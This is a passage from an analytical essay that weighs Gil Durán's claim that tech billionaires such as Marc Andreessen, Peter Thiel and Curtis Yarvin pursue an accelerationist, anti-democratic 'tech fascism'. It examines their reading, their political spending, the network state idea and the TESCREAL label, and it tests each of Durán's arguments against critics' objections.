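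In *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, Munger (2023) writes that Land believes capitalism and humanity are incompatible and chooses capitalism, though Munger concedes that Land would call the choice an illusion. Andreessen supports capitalism too, but denies that it is incompatible with humanity. He also disagrees with Land on race. d'Ancona reports that Land professes "race realism" and rejects the postwar ethical order because he thinks ethnic groups differ in their average traits. Andreessen writes that technology "doesn't care about your ethnicity, race, religion" and is open to anyone with a cheap laptop.

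### Durán's genealogy

Durán traces the tech right's ideas to different people. He begins with *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg. He told Hayes that the book predicted that digital money would let the rich move their wealth beyond the reach of governments, that automation would destroy most jobs, and that democracies would then collapse. A few wealthy people would live as sovereigns, bound by no country's laws.

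This book influenced Peter Thiel, who partly credits it for PayPal. But Durán overstates its influence when he says that Thiel found "his entire worldview" in it, since he also says that Thiel was already quite right-wing in college. Durán dismisses its authors as conspiracy theorists who had no credibility left by the time they wrote it, though Rees-Mogg had edited The Times of London for 14 years.

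In The New Republic's *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas*, Durán describes Yarvin's "Patchwork", a plan to replace nations with tens or even hundreds of thousands of tiny countries. A joint-stock corporation would govern each one "without regard to the residents' opinions". Residents who disliked their government could move, and the risk of losing them is meant to keep it in check, much as the risk of losing customers does for a shop. Durán objects that they could move only to another corporation with absolute power. Yarvin admits that nobody could hold San Francisco's corporation to a promise never to cut off its residents' hands. Durán then discusses Balaji Srinivasan and the network state.

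Andreessen's list of saints does not include Thiel, Yarvin, Srinivasan, or James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, who wrote *The Sovereign Individual*. The list's nearest link to them is Land. Hope Not Hate's *Silicon Valley’s Dark Enlightenment* credits his blog with spreading Yarvin's writing in the 2010s, when Yarvin was publishing less. *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, an essay in the art journal e-flux, pictures Thiel as a king with Yarvin and Land as his knights. However, according to Kritik Bakis' profile, Yarvin and Land first met at the San Francisco party, where they "didn't seem to have much to say to each other".

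Durán does not seem to have discussed the list of saints in his articles or interviews. Vice and Munger criticized Andreessen's use of Land in October 2023, before Durán began his New Republic series, and Vice also made the point about Marinetti. Andreessen left Srinivasan and Yarvin off the list, but he has supported both by praising Srinivasan's book and helping to finance Yarvin's company.

### From reading to believing

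In a passage that China Heritage's *Contra Trump* reprints, Durán describes his work as mostly a survey of what tech billionaires read, think and say. He adds that their beliefs show where they want to take us. The inference from what they read to what they believe is weak. According to Kritik Bakis' profile, Land's admirers at the party included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet their questions "did not suggest particularly right-wing sympathies" and were mostly about what would happen next.

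Land doubts that he converted anyone. D'Ancona quotes him as saying that the influence ran "completely the other way", from Silicon Valley to him. He may be too modest, but engineers who already felt that AI was slipping out of anyone's control could well have recognized their own experience in his writing.

Andreessen may also have chosen some names to show off or to annoy people. Munger calls the list "simply a clout bomb". The first entry is Beff Jezos, and the writer Max Read, quoted in Observational Epidemiology (2023), thought e/acc was less a philosophy than a gathering point for bored men with MBAs. But Munger also complains that Andreessen "specifically and repeatedly endorses" Land's philosophy, which he could hardly do without meaning some of it. Andreessen's description of Land as his favorite philosopher is better evidence of his views than Land's inclusion as the 43rd name in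 an alphabetical list.

Guilt by association can also lead to serious errors. Vice treated effective accelerationism and effective altruism as parts of a single official ideology, and attributed a recent letter warning of an AI apocalypse to accelerationists, who mock such warnings.

A better test of each influence is what the manifesto would lose without it. Much of Andreessen's case against central planning depends on Hayek. Land supplies a striking phrase, but Andreessen could rebuild the loop without him, using Ricardo and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he also cites. Marinetti supplies three sentences that the argument doesn't need.

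That makes the three sentences harder to excuse. Andreessen could have quoted almost anyone in praise of invention, and he chose Marinetti, who glorified war and then helped to found fascism. At the least, the association didn't bother him, and he may have enjoyed the offense it would cause. It doesn't follow that he wants a dictator, but he continues in Marinetti's manner after the quotation, telling readers that "we are not victims, we are conquerors" and comparing humanity to an apex predator. People who see progress as conquest may not have much patience with a public that wants to vote on it.

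## How accelerationism serves the tech right, on Durán's account

Durán thinks the politics of the tech right make sense only as the product of a faith. Speaking to Hayes in August 2026, he asked why billionaires, who have less reason than anyone to complain about the American system, would want to destroy it. He answers that they believe AI will bring something like salvation, and they come to see democracy as an obstacle because laws and voters might slow AI down. In his account, they spend crypto and AI money to win political power, and they ally with Donald Trump because he is open to a deal. They ultimately want a world of privately governed territories.

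Andreessen fits some parts of this story much better than others. Durán's publisher, Simon & Schuster, lists Andreessen with Thiel, Srinivasan and Musk as one of the movement's "modern apostles". The record mostly supports Brian Tanguay's review in the California Review of Books, which gives Andreessen a smaller role, as someone who lent legitimacy to ideas that others had worked out.

### AI as salvation

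For the faith, Durán relies on TESCREAL, an acronym that the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined for seven beliefs:

- transhumanism, which wants technology to carry people past their biological limits
- extropianism, an optimistic and libertarian version of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects machines smarter than people to transform the world soon
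- cosmism, which hopes to spread minds through space
- rationalism, here an online community that tries to reason better and worries a great deal about AI
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which puts the very distant future at the center of ethics

Durán told Hayes that these beliefs share the idea of an "AI God" that will let people live forever and merge with machines. He thinks they correspond directly to Christianity's promises of eternal life, an ascent to the heavens and a paradise once the enemy is beaten.

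Other critics see a religion here. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a cult-like belief that superintelligence will solve all of humanity's problems, which makes building it quickly both a moral duty and "the investment opportunity of a lifetime". Disconnect's *The religion of techno-optimism* describes Andreessen's manifesto in religious terms. Max Olson, who shared the manifesto on Substack and said it closely matched his own beliefs, also asked whether this ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status".

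Andreessen does use this kind of language, for example when he calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". But he doesn't promise a god or eternal life, and he says he doesn't believe in utopia.

The "thermodynamic god" is e/acc's half-joking name for the physical tendency that its founders think has driven life from the beginning. Durán gets it wrong when he describes it to Hayes as "this mysterious boom loop" that will appear if we burn enough fossil fuels, because the founders think it already exists.

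The resemblance to Christianity is real, but many movements that promise a better future share it, including socialism. It helps explain why people find AI exciting, but not why they would turn against elections.

### Democracy as the obstacle

Durán told Hayes that "the only thing standing in the way" of unlimited acceleration is democracy, by which he means law, regulation and what ordinary people want. He infers that billionaires have a religious motive for attacking the present system because they are winning under it and so, he thinks, can't have a rational one. But successful people often want more, and these investors had specific complaints about the Biden administration.

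In Chicago Booth Review's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* (2025), the economist Luigi Zingales suggests a more plausible mechanism. If you expect AI to upend society within a few years and care about technology more than anything else, he writes, "you want an authoritarian regime to keep the losers silent," much as the British government sent soldiers against the Luddites, who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Zingales admits that he is "putting words in their mouth", but his version explains why someone in a hurry to advance technology might fear voters, and it doesn't depend on belief in an AI god.

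The evidence that anyone in this circle rejects democracy comes mainly from Thiel and Yarvin. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. In *The NYT Catches Up to The Nerd Reich* (September 2026), Durán quotes the writer Astra Taylor, who says that Thiel cultivated this worldview alongside his fellow investor David Sacks. The charge against Sacks is guilt by association, though he and Thiel have been close since college.

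Andreessen's complaints are about officials. He said in December 2024 that people in the Biden administration had told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would let only a few large companies build the technology. Zingales's co-host, the journalist Bethany McLean, notes that the White House's account differs so much that the two sides might have been "in two entirely different rooms". Whichever account is right, someone who thinks an administration is ruining his industry can campaign against it, as Andreessen did.

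### Crypto and AI money

Durán's argument about money is much better supported, and it involves Andreessen directly. Durán told Hayes that crypto "wasn't even a player in politics 10 years ago". In the 2024 elections, Fairshake, a crypto-funded super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on congressional races. Fairshake's three largest funders were a16z and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple.

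Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Both lost. The ads seldom mentioned crypto, but other politicians could still see that opposing the industry might lose them an election.

Durán says the AI industry is now following the same strategy, and he is right. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman were among the backers of a new super PAC, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million in commitments. Musk alone spent at least $291 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024, according to Barrett, who reported in September 2026 that Musk was expected to spend another $100 million on the midterms.

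Durán calls crypto "a weapon of mass corruption". But the crypto super PAC Fairshake also spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, win Senate seats. An industry behaves this way when it wants friendly lawmakers whichever party wins. This is bad for democracy, but it suggests that the industry isn't preparing to abolish Congress.

### Trump as the vehicle

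Durán told KQED that tech investors see Trump's movement as "a political technology for seizing power", and Trump himself as "the tool, the vehicle, the product". He also calls Trump a "heat shield", because Trump attracts anger that Durán thinks should be directed at the billionaires. Few reviewers dispute that the billionaires are using Trump, and The Week's *Book reviews* quotes Steve Rose of The Guardian agreeing that they are.

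Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast in July 2024, and each gave $2.5 million to a super PAC that supported him. Horowitz said the future of their business, of technology and of America was at stake. Three months later he told the firm's staff that he and his wife would also donate to Kamala Harris's campaign because she was a friend.

The support for Trump brought results. In December 2024 Trump named Sacks his AI and crypto czar, and in January 2025 he revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. Durán told KQED that The New York Times had shown how Sacks's decisions benefited companies he and his friends had invested in.

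The industry also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. The House voted in May 2025 to bar them from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this was weaker than the ban the Senate had removed.

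This episode gives Durán some of his best evidence, because a president pursued by decree what almost every senator had voted against. It also shows how little the industry had achieved with its money. Many of Trump's supporters opposed the ban, and they distrust large technology companies as much as Durán does.

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that backing Trump backfired on the accelerationists. There is a good case for this. In 2025 Trump put tariffs on imported equipment, proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, and imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled workers. But he has also removed rules on AI, and his backers may care more about those.

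### The network state

Srinivasan defines a network state as an online community that acts together, buys land around the world with its members' money, and eventually wins diplomatic recognition. Durán describes the result as a set of "corporate-run tech city states" that would replace existing nations and democracy.

Durán told KQED that the movement has a second method, which it calls "voice", of using wealth and influence to take over existing institutions. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that people unhappy with an organization can either leave it or try to change it. Because Durán's theory includes both methods, leaving the government and lobbying it count as the same plan, and almost any political action by a billionaire would seem to confirm the theory.

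Some projects do resemble what Srinivasan describes. Durán points to Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, and to Trump's campaign promise of ten "Freedom Cities", though he concedes that Trump hasn't said much about them lately. But Srinivasan moved his own school for future founders to Kazakhstan after Malaysia threw it out, according to Tech Won't Save Us' *Tech Fascism Has Come for American Democracy* (2026). In a Slate review quoted by The Week, Laura Miller calls Durán's book "much-needed" but thinks he may give "too much credence to the viability" of these dreams.

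Benson, rather than Durán, lists Andreessen among the network state's supporters. Apart from praising Srinivasan's book, the most relevant thing Andreessen has done is invest in California Forever, a company that wants to build a new city in Solano County. Its backers spent nearly a billion dollars on land, much of it bought in secret. Durán told Hayes that the company abandoned its ballot measure because polls found 70% of voters opposed, including many Republicans, and that it was now seeking a state law to exempt the city from some existing laws.

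Durán is right to object to the secrecy and the attempt to bypass voters, but property developers have long done both. The investors include Reid Hoffman, one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. People who moved to the city would still be Californians and could still vote.

### One project or several

A critical review in the magazine Compact finds a contradiction in Durán's book. Durán treats the tech right's ideas as ridiculous but says its members used them as a blueprint for taking over the world, which leaves it unclear how such silly ideas could have worked so well.

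Compact argues that large states have not collapsed as *The Sovereign Individual* predicted. Thiel wrote in a 2020 introduction to the book that the biggest development since its publication was the rise of China, and that "AI is communist" because it helps central governments. Many of the most successful people in the tech industry want to be closer to the state. Musk's SpaceX launches satellites for the American government, and Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, thinks Silicon Valley owes the country help with defense.

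Compact also doubts that Thiel is "the real power behind the throne", as Durán calls him, because Thiel stayed out of the 2024 campaign and has spent much of his time since then lecturing on theology. This goes a little too far, since Barrett notes that Thiel bankrolled Vance's political career and still gives millions to protect the Republican majority in Congress. Still, having Vance as a protégé in the White House doesn't mean Thiel runs it.

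Even some of Durán's allies see less unity in the far right than he does. Astra Taylor, who wrote *End Times Fascism* with Naomi Klein, calls it "a fractious movement" (Taylor and desikan, 2026, *Astra Taylor on Big Tech, Fascism and Reclaiming Democratic Power*).

The split became much more visible in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him. In November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules against their competitors.

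Amodei and Hassabis were never on the tech right, so their views are weak evidence of whether it is united. Musk's views are stronger evidence, because he was its biggest donor and supported a slowdown. Sacks's reply is also awkward for Durán, who agrees that AI executives profit from frightening people. On that question, Durán is closer to Sacks, Trump's adviser, than to the advocates of regulation.

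In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. That month, the AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. In its view, AI hadn't decided many votes outside some local races, but strong AI legislation was now much more likely, if Trump would sign it.

Durán deserves some credit for telling KQED in December 2025 that the tech investors were about to learn "what happens when everybody hates you". But the result fits badly with his slogan that we can have billionaires or democracy and not both, because the billionaires spent freely and still didn't get what they wanted from voters.

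### Profit or faith

The simplest alternative to Durán's account is that the tech right's leaders wanted to make money and the government was in their way. The political scientist Dave Karpf defends this view in Hendrix (2024), *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump*, and considers the philosophy a cover for that motive. Andreessen and Horowitz had invested heavily in crypto, Biden's regulators began asking whether crypto companies were selling unregistered securities, and the Republican platform promised the industry what it wanted.

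Compact adds an explanation from Jacob Silverman's book *Gilded Rage*. Near-zero interest rates gave venture capital firms plenty of cash in the 2010s, which let investors think of themselves as idealists. When rates rose sharply in 2022, they needed government help, and Trump was willing to provide it.

Durán replies in the book that the embrace of Trump "wasn't just about money", and that the industry "revealed its true face". But Thiel read *The Sovereign Individual* in the 1990s, and many of the TESCREAL beliefs are just as old, yet Compact cites a 2017 survey of 600 tech elites in which only 8% had voted for Trump. Higher interest rates and the crackdown on crypto can explain why the industry moved right when it did, but long-held beliefs can't.

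Beliefs that serve the tech right can still be sincere. Henry Farrell, another political scientist in Hendrix's discussion, thinks Andreessen and Horowitz sincerely see entrepreneurs as the heroes of human progress, and were hurt when senior officials wouldn't meet them. In Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, Farrell writes that Silicon Valley has become "drunk on its own business model", so that markets and AI become objects of worship. Zingales similarly argues that most people come to believe whatever suits their interests, and he thinks Andreessen would pass a lie-detector test "with flying colors".

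The best account of Andreessen seems to be that he believes what he says, but his beliefs changed with his interests. According to Zingales, he was a solid Democrat who financed Obama's campaign and voted for Clinton and Biden. If so, he could change again now that Democrats control Congress, though he would be harder to win back if he were preparing for the arrival of a god.

### Rivals in one acronym

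TESCREAL is also a weak explanation because it groups effective altruists with e/acc supporters, who chose their movement's name to mock effective altruism. Torres responded to this problem in *"Effective Accelerationism" and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023) by calling the quarrel a family dispute. Both sides hope that advanced AI will let our descendants spread through the universe, and they disagree mainly about how likely it is to kill us first.

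That is a fair description of many people in both groups, though plenty of effective altruists work on malaria or chicken farming and have no interest in colonizing space. The disagreement about risk matters most to Durán's argument. He says that belief in a godlike AI leads people to see law and regulation as the obstacle. Many effective altruists hold that belief and think governments should regulate AI much more strictly. So the belief can't be enough to turn someone against democracy without something else, such as confidence that AI is safe or a large investment in it.

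Durán told Hayes that explaining each of the seven beliefs "could take all day". His argument needs only one distinction, which the acronym obscures, between people who want elected governments to control AI and people who don't.

### The word "fascism"

Durán defines tech fascism in several ways. He told KQED that it means replacing democracy with corporate autocracy. He told Hayes that the tech billionaires are fascist "on one basic level" because they have aligned themselves with a fascist movement that "melds government power with corporate power with religious power". In the book, he traces "fascism" to the Italian *fascio*, or bundle, and says that tech fascism bundles powerful technologies for authoritarian ends. Compact calls this an "etymological red herring" and asks whether other kinds of government also bundle things.

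Zingales prefers Franklin Roosevelt's definition of fascism as the ownership of government by an individual, a group or any other private power. That definition fits Durán's evidence about money well, but it would also classify many ordinary oligarchies as fascist. In the United States Studies Centre's *Why Muskism is not just post-Fordist, it is post-humanist*, Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, who wrote a book on Musk, answer the question of whether he is a fascist by citing the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's remark that Muskism is worse, because fascists at least wanted some humans to survive.

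Historical fascists worshipped the nation and wanted the state to control everything. The network state would break nations into thousands of competing pieces, which is almost the reverse. Although Durán uses the word "fascism" for both Trump's alliance with the tech billionaires and their plans for new countries, it fits the alliance better.

The word "fascism" invites an argument about Mussolini that Durán doesn't need to win. Readers who already agree with him don't mind the word. Vetter (2026), in *Frightened Little Boys*, finds it convincing that these men want "nothing short of the eradication of democracy as we know it". But Durán's own phrase "corporate autocracy" describes his fear more exactly, and makes it easier to see that Yarvin has openly advocated such a system, while Andreessen has not.
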